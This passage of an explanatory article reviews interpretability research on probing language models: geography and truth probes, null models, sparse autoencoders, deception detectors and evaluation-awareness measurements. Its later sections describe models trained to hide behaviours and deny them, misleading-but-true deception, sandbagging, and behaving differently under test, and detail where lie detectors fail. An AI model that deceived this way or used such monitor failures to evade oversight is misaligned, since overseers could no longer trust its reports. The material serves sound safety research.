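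Barenholtz used a stronger baseline, static word vectors such as GloVe. Each word has a single vector, whatever its context, based on which words appear near it in a large collection of text. The averaged vectors of the words in each place name predicted the place's coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. The vectors contain this information because writing about a region has its own vocabulary. Names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", and names of places further south have vectors closer to that of "dengue".

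Two places with the same name have the same averaged word vector, so Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which give each place its own. The table covers the 5,984 test places that have an article vector. The third column gives the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country.

| Source of the prediction | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error |
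| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia on R², as Barenholtz emphasises, but Pythia's median error is half as large. R² squares the errors, so one place that is 8,000 kilometres off counts as much as 64 places that are 1,000 kilometres off, and the typical place has little influence on the score. The article vectors also have an unfair advantage, because Barenholtz supplies the identity of each place, while a language model has to infer it from the name.

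R² is also a poor measure of whether a model has a map. Predicting that every place lies at the average position of its country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than for any of the models. A probe could therefore score very well by decoding only a place's country from the model and learning each country's position from the training labels.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem and tested for it by leaving out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the share rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out, which is still far better than guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position. For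 New York City, leaving out a borough raised the share from 0.262 to 0.433, which is close to guessing. Gurnee and Tegmark called the results "weak evidence" that the model itself had learned the features that the probes read.

Barenholtz made the test harder by leaving out whole continents, and every set of vectors and activations then did worse than always guessing the average position. In another experiment, Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's activations that could be predicted from the country. A probe could then no longer place anything on the world map, but the predictions of a new probe trained on what remained correlated with position within countries (0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude). Llama-2's activations therefore contain a good deal of geography beyond country labels, even though the usual score hardly depends on it.

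The static vectors show that good predictions of coordinates don't have to come from a network's processing. The information in the vectors may still be about geography. Text mentions dengue alongside tropical places because dengue occurs there, and a language model can only learn about the world from text like this. Barenholtz claims only that decoding can't distinguish world models from stored word associations, not that language models lack world models.

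Gurnee and Tegmark tried a small intervention for dates. They found a single neuron in the 7-billion-weight model whose activity correlated with when a work came out, and fixed that activity at various values while the model completed sentences about when a work was written. This could change the predicted decade for each of the three works shown (a song, a film and a book). The result is some evidence that the model uses information about time, but three famous works are too few to establish how generally it does so.

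### Choosing what to randomise

The Pythia experiment shows that a p-value depends on which parts of the network the researcher randomises. Méloux and colleagues list several possible null models and recommend that researchers state which they used. The table describes four of these models.

| Null model | What it keeps | What beating it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All weights randomised | The network's design | Training made the property easier to read, perhaps only by improving the word vectors |
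| Blocks randomised, word vectors kept | The design and the trained word vectors | Trained blocks leave the property easier to read than random blocks do |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | The finding depends on particular neurons or fixed directions |
| An early checkpoint, saved during training | Everything learned up to that point | Later training made the property easier to read |

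Rotation is useless for testing the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. The complaint probe, with weights (2, −1), gives the activation (1.5, 0.5) a score of 2.5. A quarter turn changes the activation to (−0.5, 1.5). A probe trained on the rotated activations would learn the rotated weights (1, 2), so the score would still be −0.5 + 3 = 2.5. All B rotated copies would tie with the original, and p would be 1 however good the probe was. But rotation mixes the neurons, so it is a good test of a claim that one particular neuron tracks dates.

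Early checkpoints have a different limitation, because a developer usually trains a model once and may have only one checkpoint from a given stage. With a single null model, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. Adding checkpoints from the same run doesn't solve this, because they resemble one another. Early checkpoints are more useful for showing when a property became readable than for testing significance.

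### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

So far, the researcher has chosen a property and looked for it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that looks for properties without labels. It learns a large collection of directions and is trained to rebuild each activation by adding up multiples of only a few of them. Suppose the collection contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also twice the third, and training favours this description because it uses fewer directions. In practice, the collection may have 64 times as many directions as the activation has numbers, while only 32 are used for any one activation. Researchers hope that each direction will correspond to a recognisable concept.

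There are too many directions to examine by hand, so researchers give a language model the texts in which a direction is most active and have it write an explanation, such as "words about late deliveries". To check the explanation, they mark words in other texts and have a language model judge, from the explanation alone, whether the marked words are the ones that activate the direction. If the model can tell correct markings from incorrect ones, the explanation gets a high AUROC.

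Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on randomised versions of them. They scored explanations for 100 directions from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Standard measures of how well the autoencoder rebuilds activations were often similar too. In the smallest model, explanations for the randomised versions scored noticeably worse. An earlier study of single-layer models also found a clear difference.

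In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it occurred, and the explanations scored close to chance. So the random networks' high scores depend on each word having a consistent vector, and the sentiment result probably does too.

The autoencoders did find different things in trained and random networks. Directions typically responded to only one or a few tokens in the random networks, while those in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. A direction that responds only to "kettle" is easy to explain and check, so it gets a high score even though it can arise in an untrained network. The score measures only whether an explanation fits. Heap and colleagues recommend also measuring how abstract the directions are and routinely comparing results with those from randomised networks.

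They suggest that random networks may keep a structure already present in language, where any given concept appears only rarely. Chess may lack this structure, since a useful concept such as a fork needn't be rare. Earlier researchers found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones.

Méloux and colleagues cite later studies in which sparse autoencoders often failed to carry over to new settings or tasks, and in which small, deliberately chosen changes to the input disrupted the concepts the autoencoders appeared to find.

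### When two explanations fit equally well

Beating a random network is weak evidence for a claim, because training changes almost everything about a network and a trained one will often score higher for unrelated reasons. Méloux and colleagues say that full randomisation leaves no dead salmon artefacts, but it rules out only those that a random network would also produce. The best null model is built to work the way a sceptic thinks the trained model does. For geography, static word vectors are a much stronger baseline than random blocks.

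Even a finding that beats every rival may be one of several that fit. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to understand completely. A similar case in the shop's chatbot would have two units, A and B, that both switch on when a message is a complaint, and the chatbot would apologise if either was on. A common way to test an explanation is to switch off everything it leaves out and check whether the behaviour continues. With B off, the chatbot still apologises to exactly the right customers, so the explanation that A produces the apologies passes. With A off instead, the explanation that B produces them passes too. The explanation that both units produce them also passes.

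All three explanations make perfect predictions, so the researcher needs a different intervention, such as forcing one unit on when the message is not a complaint. More messages won't help, and neither will preferring the simplest explanation, since A alone and B alone are equally simple.

| Explanation | Complaints, with everything else switched off | Other messages, A forced on | Other messages, B forced on |
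| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | apology | apology | no apology |
| B alone | apology | no apology | apology |
| Both A and B | apology | apology | apology |
| What the chatbot does | apology | apology | apology |

Only the explanation with both units predicts all the results. Here, it was easy to see which intervention would distinguish the candidate explanations. In a large network, a second route may operate only in some contexts, and researchers generally don't know in advance how to expose it. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers in this position report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method returned.

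The two accounts of Llama-2's geography are hard to separate for the same reason. A model with an internal map and a model with a label for each country would give almost the same probe scores for places in countries the probe was trained on. The scores should differ when a country is left out of training. In that test, the probes did worse than expected from a good map but better than expected from country labels alone. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, a hierarchy of overlapping regional labels could also produce that result.

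## Directions said to show truth or deception

Rival explanations for a probe's success are even harder to separate when the probe is meant to detect truth. True statements tend to be widely believed, to appear in textbooks and to consist of likely words. A probe that detects any of these traits will do well on a typical list of true and false sentences.

Since 2022, researchers have claimed both that a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones and that a probe can detect when a model is deceiving someone. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model can repeat a popular mistake without deceiving anyone, and it can mislead people without saying anything false.

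### Searching for truth without labels

To train an ordinary probe for truth, a researcher needs to know the right answers, but people may be unable to check some of a model's answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need to be given the right answers. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a question.

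Each question becomes a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher runs both through the model and saves the activation at the last token. The two activations differ because the last words differ, and perhaps also because only one of the texts is true. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "Yes" and p₋ for "No". Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower this loss, averaged over all pairs:

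> loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5, since a probe that always gave 0.5 would otherwise have a loss of zero.

If the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" (p₊) and 0.2 to "No" (p₋), the loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2², or 0.05. The loss would be 0.25 if the probe gave 0.5 to both, and 1.45 if it gave 0.9 to both. To answer the question, the researcher averages p₊ and 1 − p₋, which gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

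A probe that gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" also has a loss of 0.05, although these values imply that cats aren't mammals. The loss never uses the correct answers, so it doesn't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for falsehood. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the higher accuracy. No reported accuracy can therefore fall below 50 per cent, and a probe that guesses at random would average about 52 per cent on 400 test questions.

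The tests of CCS covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and reading comprehension. CCS was 71.2 per cent accurate on average, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS did better than the model's own answers for GPT-J (61.7 against 56.0 per cent) but worse for RoBERTa (62.1 against 64.3 per cent).

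Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by placing wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The model's activations evidently still contained the right answers when its output was wrong. This evidence comes from a single model, since most of the others weren't misled.

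### Why the loss doesn't single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve a perfect loss. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it doesn't. Now take a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h:

> loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

A probe that answers "Yes" to every question about animals and "No" to every other question is perfectly consistent and confident, even though its answers are unrelated to the truth.

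The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. They used pairs of film-review prompts ending in "positive" or "negative", and added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to 50 per cent. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, instead identified the inserted word with 100 per cent accuracy.

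In a second experiment, Farquhar and colleagues inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, so her opinion was useful for predicting the text that followed. They add that the probes may have detected only whether the two sentiment words in the text matched, rather than anyone's opinion.

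In a third experiment, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion of the text in question. It showed Alice identifying the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which Alice always got wrong out of dislike for capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for texts about companies and mostly correct answers for other texts. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the correct topic.

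Even ordinary changes to a prompt affected the probes' results. On questions about common misconceptions, the probes were more accurate when the prompt began with instructions to interpret each question literally. Someone who doesn't know the right answers has no principled way to choose between such prompts.

The consistency rule may not contribute much, because CCS often gave the same answers as a method without the rule that finds the direction in which the pairs differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS implicitly assumes that once the difference between the two endings is removed, the most prominent remaining difference will be knowledge.

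These results are evidence against searching for truth without labels, but not against the existence of a truth direction. A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the model's activations contained the information.

### Statements with "not"

Training probes on labelled statements doesn't solve the problem by itself. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an earlier set of such probes for a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights. They trained the probes on true and false statements about several topics, then tested them on a topic left out of training and on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers.

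| Topic | Ordinary statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, other negations in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

For the last column, the training data included the ordinary versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other topic. Accuracy was still poor, even though Levinstein and Herrmann reported the best of ten probes each time.

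Scores of 37 to 41 per cent are well below chance, so the probes had learned something whose relation to truth tends to reverse when "not" is added. They may have learned whether the words in a statement belong together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, so a probe that detects this will classify the statement as true with or without "not".

They also tried CCS on statements paired with their negations. The loss was close to zero (0.003 to 0.013), but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At two of the three layers, the probe had mostly learned which sentence contained "not". It gave ordinary statements an average probability of at least 0.97 and negated ones at most 0.04. Subtracting each group's average should have prevented a linear probe from detecting this difference, but the probes in these runs had a hidden layer and could use other differences that remained.

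Levinstein and Herrmann argue that stricter consistency rules wouldn't help much. The probabilities that a statement is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1, and this holds for any other property in place of "commonly believed". Labelled data is limited because researchers can only label clear-cut statements, for which truth nearly always coincides with being easy to verify or acceptable to say. Levinstein and Herrmann consider it an open empirical question whether models have beliefs.

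### Cleaner statements and interventions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to distinguish truth from some of these alternatives. They wrote simple, uncontroversial statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negated or reversed versions. They then tested whether probes trained on one kind of statement worked on another, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights.

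In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were more than 95 per cent accurate on Spanish translations. The two kinds of sentence share few surface cues, so this is much better evidence that the probes track truth than high accuracy on more number comparisons would be.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether their probes merely detect how probable a text is. For Spanish translations, truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For negated translations, the correlation is −0.89, because a sentence that begins "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" is more likely to continue with "meat" than with any particular unrelated word. Marks and Tegmark trained control probes on text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on some datasets but worse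 than chance on others where probable statements tend to be false. The truth probes must therefore have used something besides probability.

For the interventions, they gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and an unlabelled third, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" as the next word. They then added the probe's direction to the activations for false statements:

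> effect = (difference after the edit − difference before) / (difference for true statements − difference before)

If the difference averages −0.8 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the edit raises the average for false statements to −0.1, the effect is 0.7 / 1.4, or 0.5. An effect of 1 means the model, after the edit, labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The table shows the effects on Spanish translations.

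| Statements used to find the direction | 13 billion, trained probe | 13 billion, difference in means | 70 billion, trained probe | 70 billion, difference in means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Numbers, "larger" and "smaller" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

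The truth probes were about equally accurate on these translations, but the difference-in-means directions had much larger effects in the smaller model. As with BERT, a probe's accuracy was a poor indicator of what the model uses.

The last row raises doubt about the claim about truth, because a direction from text with no factual content had nearly as large an effect as one from statements about cities. It was less effective at making true statements look false (0.54 and 0.27 for the two models, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 for cities and their negations). Marks and Tegmark think this direction may work because truth and probability are so closely correlated in Spanish translations. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where they are not correlated in this way, would be a better test.

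They also acknowledge that their statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". A model could plausibly learn something like truth because it helps to predict text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer network on data with this pattern. The network first memorised individual facts and only later developed a linear separation between true and false.

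### Combinations of features

The failures on negated statements make more sense if a model linearly encodes both truth and a combination of truth and negation. In this table, 1 means yes and −1 means no.

| Statement | True | Words belong together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |

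The last column matches truth for statements without "not" and is the opposite of truth for statements with it. This kind of combination is an exclusive or. The linear probes for black and white discs failed because the Othello network didn't encode such a combination linearly. Here, the danger is that the model does encode it linearly and the probe picks it up.

Suppose an activation contains two numbers, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether it would be true without the word "not", each 1 for yes and −1 for no. The two numbers are identical for statements without "not", so a probe trained only on those statements can't distinguish them. If the probe gives them weights of 0.8 and 1.2, it correctly scores "Paris is in France" as 2 and "Paris is in Japan" as −2. But "Paris is not in France" scores −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4, so the probe classifies it as true, and it misclassifies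 every other negated statement too.

Marks and Tegmark saw signs of this. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was roughly opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were aligned. Training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer, as one would expect if the opposites remove the correlation between truth and the combination.

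It is useful for a language model to encode whether words belong together, but informal experiments with the 13-billion-parameter model suggest that it also linearly encodes combinations with no obvious use, such as whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present. The "Banana" result also suggests this, because a linear probe can answer "positive" after "Banana" and "negative" after "Shed" only if the activations encode the combination of the inserted word and the sentiment word.

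This threatens transfer to any new kind of data. If a feature never varied in training (all the statements were in English, say, or none was about the future), then truth and the combination of truth with that feature are identical in the training data. If 20 features stayed constant, there are 20 such combinations, and researchers can rule out only those whose features they think to vary. The problem is worse if models encode these combinations strongly. The good transfer in the larger Llama-2 models suggests that many are weakly encoded.

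A probe can also score below 50 per cent because of how the data was split, rather than because it learned a reversed feature. Suppose a dataset has five true and five false statements about India, and a random split puts all the true ones and three of the false ones in the training set. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will then label the two remaining false statements as true. Levinstein and Herrmann's results don't have this problem, because their test statements came from separate datasets.

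Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, propose another explanation for why some probes can pick the correct answer to a question. They suspect that these probes detect which answer the model favours. They trained some probes only on questions where the model favoured the correct answer, and others only on questions where it favoured a wrong one. Both sets of questions were labelled correctly. In all twelve comparisons, probes trained on the first set did better than choosing the answer whose words the model gave the highest probability, and probes trained on the second set did worse. Some probes trained only to rank wrong answers by the model's preference could still pick out correct ones. A probe that detects the model's preferred answer may be good enough for someone who wants to know what the model "believes", but it does not show whether that answer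 is true.

### Training a probe on instructed lies

A deception probe should respond when a model says something it has the information to know is false, but not when it makes an honest mistake. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published an influential linear probe of this kind in 2025. Cooney, Africa and Irving rebuilt it and tested it widely in *Did you lie?* (2026).

To train the probe, researchers give the model an instruction to be honest or to deceive, followed by a factual statement with its last five words cut off. The probe learns to distinguish the two instructions using the activations at the last five remaining tokens. To judge a new reply, researchers average the probe's score over all the reply's tokens and compare the average with a threshold, chosen so that the probe flags 1 per cent of ordinary chat replies.

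Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe detected at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies at this threshold. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary replies, instead of from each reply's average score. Setting the threshold as described lowered detection in a role-play test from 96 to 73.2 per cent.

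Such a small change can matter because most tokens in a pool come from long replies. Suppose 98 replies of 300 tokens all score below 1, and two replies of five tokens score 3. A threshold of 1 flags only 10 of the 29,410 tokens, far fewer than 1 per cent, but it flags two of the 100 replies, twice the intended rate. To flag no more than one reply in 100, the threshold would have to rise to about 3, and the probe would then miss every deceptive reply that scores between 1 and 3.

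AUROC doesn't reveal such problems because it averages over all possible thresholds. If the scores of honest and deceptive replies follow two bell curves of equal width, each AUROC implies a detection rate at any chosen false positive rate.

| AUROC | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 0.1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 9% | 2% |
| 0.91 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
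| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 would miss half of the lies at a 1 per cent false positive rate if its scores for lies and for honest replies followed bell curves of equal width. Even at that rate, most of the replies it flags can be honest when lies are rare. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so researchers should report the detection rate at the threshold they intend to use, and check the false positive rate on honest replies of the kind they intend to monitor.

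### New kinds of lie

Testing a probe on new topics is not enough to show that it detects deception. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But each subject had only 12 facts and the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. The paper recommends training on one format of deception and testing on another.

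Cooney and colleagues ran a much broader test. They took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then used 64 prompts to make it lie and 64 to keep it honest. Some of the lying prompts directly told the model to lie, while others used pressure or role-play. Across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, the Goldowsky-Dill probe and three other detectors all tended to work better on more capable models.

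They then studied lies that came from training instead of from a prompt, using 13 models they had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One model, for example, treats the user as female but says it has no information about the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form. The model's written reasoning mentions the hidden fact, which is evidence that the denial is a lie.

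The table shows median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest replies that the detector does not flag, so guessing gives 0.5. The second detector probes the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The third measures how strongly the model favours each answer to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
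| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means the detection rate was only 4 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. The same probe's AUROC of 0.75 makes it look considerably better.

Training wasn't the only cause of the decline. When Cooney and colleagues prompted an ordinary model to keep the secret about gender, the Goldowsky-Dill probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.5, which is chance level. It evidently doesn't work on this kind of lie, whether the lie comes from training or from a prompt. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so training probably did cause its decline on the trained models.

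A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. It had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Other tests have also been discouraging. Cooney and colleagues report that tests on Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of prompted and trained lies, found near-chance balanced accuracy in many settings for both the Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated-questions method. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained whole models, instead of probes, to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but stayed between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, barely better than asking the untrained model. Detectors transferred mainly between similar settings, such as two in which the model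 claimed to be unable to do something.

A detector can also learn to recognise models' writing styles instead of deception. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in detectors that read only a model's text, looking for deliberate underperformance. The detectors caught 89 per cent of cases when the honest and deceptive texts came from a mixture of models, but 2 per cent when both came from the same model.

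Some deception involves no false statement, so a probe for falsehood can't detect it. For example, a customer might ask a shop's chatbot whether a kettle has been recalled, and the chatbot might hide the recall by replying, truthfully, that every kettle passes a safety check before it leaves the warehouse. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive with misleading statements that aren't false.

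### What counts as a lie?

All of these scores depend on labels marking which replies are deceptive, and these labels are much less certain than labels for nouns or latitudes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, identify three main problems.

- The behaviour may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to a name, without any aim of making Alice believe something false.
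- The model may be playing a role. Many tests put the model in a fictional situation that encourages deception, and it is unclear whether following such a script counts as trying to deceive.
- The prompt may change what the model treats as true. If so, an answer that contradicts what it said elsewhere could be sincere.

Suppose a shop tells its chatbot that no kettle has ever been recalled, and the chatbot repeats this to a customer. Without the instruction, it would have mentioned last year's recall. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the chatbot is lying, following a script, or relying on the shop's more recent information.

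Researchers usually compare a model's answers under different prompts to decide whether it lied. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), which uses Liars' Bench, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This test rules out ignorance as the reason for the wrong answer, but the model could still be role-playing. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) has a language model check ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, open fiction and benign omission, before it calls a reply deceptive.

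Hopkins and colleagues first labelled replies by whether the model contradicted its earlier answer, then had a stronger model review them, which changed about 25 per cent of the labels. Some models had given a different answer by chance when the prompt changed.

Cooney and colleagues checked a part of Liars' Bench in which models seem to give wrong answers to avoid helping with something harmful. For 34 per cent of the replies labelled as lies, a language model's output conflicted with the answer marked correct in the dataset. If the model was right each time, about a third of these "lies" have unsound labels, and a perfect detector could appear to miss many of them. Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is if it learns the pattern that produced them.

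Training a model to say false things doesn't guarantee that it lies. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still represents internally that the sky is blue. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of publicly available models trained to behave deceptively and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding. To show that a model is lying, a researcher has to find the hidden belief in some other setting. This is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets tend to contain the lies that are easiest to detect.

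### What the probes may be good for

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, for example that there is less than a 5 per cent chance the model believes it has a particular harmful goal. They consider this far from achievable. It would require knowing how often the detector misses the lies that matter most, and nobody has a set of such lies to test it on.

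A modest hope is that a detector could be one of several tools for deciding what to investigate. It can be useful for this even if it responds to misbehaviour in general rather than to lying specifically. Smith and colleagues have doubts about the tests, but they also think a detector with any signal at all could help, for instance by flagging suspicious replies during a safety evaluation.

In the bell-curve example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 detects 9 per cent of lies at a 1 per cent false positive rate. If lies are rare, a flagged reply is about eight times as likely to be a lie as a reply picked at random. Someone with time to read only a few hundred replies would do better to start with the flagged ones, as long as the probe works about as well on real lies as on the test lies. They couldn't assume the unflagged replies were honest, because those would include 91 per cent of the lies.

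## Whether larger models are more aware of being tested

Test awareness might seem easier to probe for than deception, because labeling a prompt as a test is easier than labeling a reply as a lie. Test awareness matters because tests are misleading if a model behaves better during them than in ordinary use. If larger models are more aware of being tested, this problem will get worse as developers build larger models.

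In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that a probe score for test awareness rose with model size across 15 models with 270 million to 70 billion weights. They described the trend as a power law and suggested that it could help forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) measured 11 models and found no rise in evaluation awareness with size. The score went up and down in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and fell steadily in Google's Gemma 2 family as the models got larger. Over all 11 models, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of size was about −0.55 (p ≈ 0.08). Manek also reported that the layer where the probe works best moves from late in small models to early in large ones.

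Noël reanalysed the published data from both studies in 2026 to find out how much, if at all, the score depends on the model.

### How the score works

Both studies built their probes from the same published set of 203 prompt pairs. Each pair has one question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM evaluation?", with two answers, one that suggests a test and one that suggests ordinary use. At each layer, the probe direction is the difference between the model's mean activations for the two kinds of answer.

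The researchers then apply these directions to 400 different prompts, half labelled as tests and half as ordinary use. They score each token of a prompt along the direction, average the scores, and calculate an AUROC for each layer. The model's overall score is

> score = the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

Suppose a model with three layers has AUROCs of 0.55, 0.31 and 0.64. The distances from 0.5 are 0.05, 0.19 and 0.14, so the score is 0.19. It comes from the second layer, where the probe ranks ordinary prompts above tests. Counting a backwards ranking as a success is defensible here. The researchers get the direction from answer tokens and apply it to whole prompts, so there is no strong reason to expect one sign. But the score can then never be negative, and taking the best layer raises it further, so a direction with no connection to testing will score well above zero.

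### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

The recipe requires prompts that announce a test and prompts that don't, but it doesn't specify their wording. Noël wrote six test framings and six ordinary-use framings, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task inside the framings was byte-for-byte identical, so any difference between the resulting directions had to come from the framing.

The table shows three of the 36 pairs on four Qwen2.5 models. All three pairs use the same test framing, which describes a supervised trial that an oversight team is watching, and differ only in the framing for ordinary use. The last column is the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

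| Framing for ordinary use | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who chose the first wording would conclude that awareness grows with model size, while one who chose the third would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94; 21 were positive and 15 were negative.

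Four points are very few for a correlation, though. If there is no trend and the scores are normally distributed, a correlation from four points is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. Its p-value is 1 − |r|, so even a correlation of 0.94 has a p-value of 0.06. Thirty-six such correlations would spread over nearly the whole range by chance, much as these did.

To check whether the trends were just noise, Noël split the 400 scoring prompts into two random halves, calculated the slope for each framing pair separately on each half, and repeated this 20 times. If the slopes depended on which prompts happened to be in the set, the two halves would disagree. Their slopes had a correlation of 0.776. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, and the usual correction for this gives

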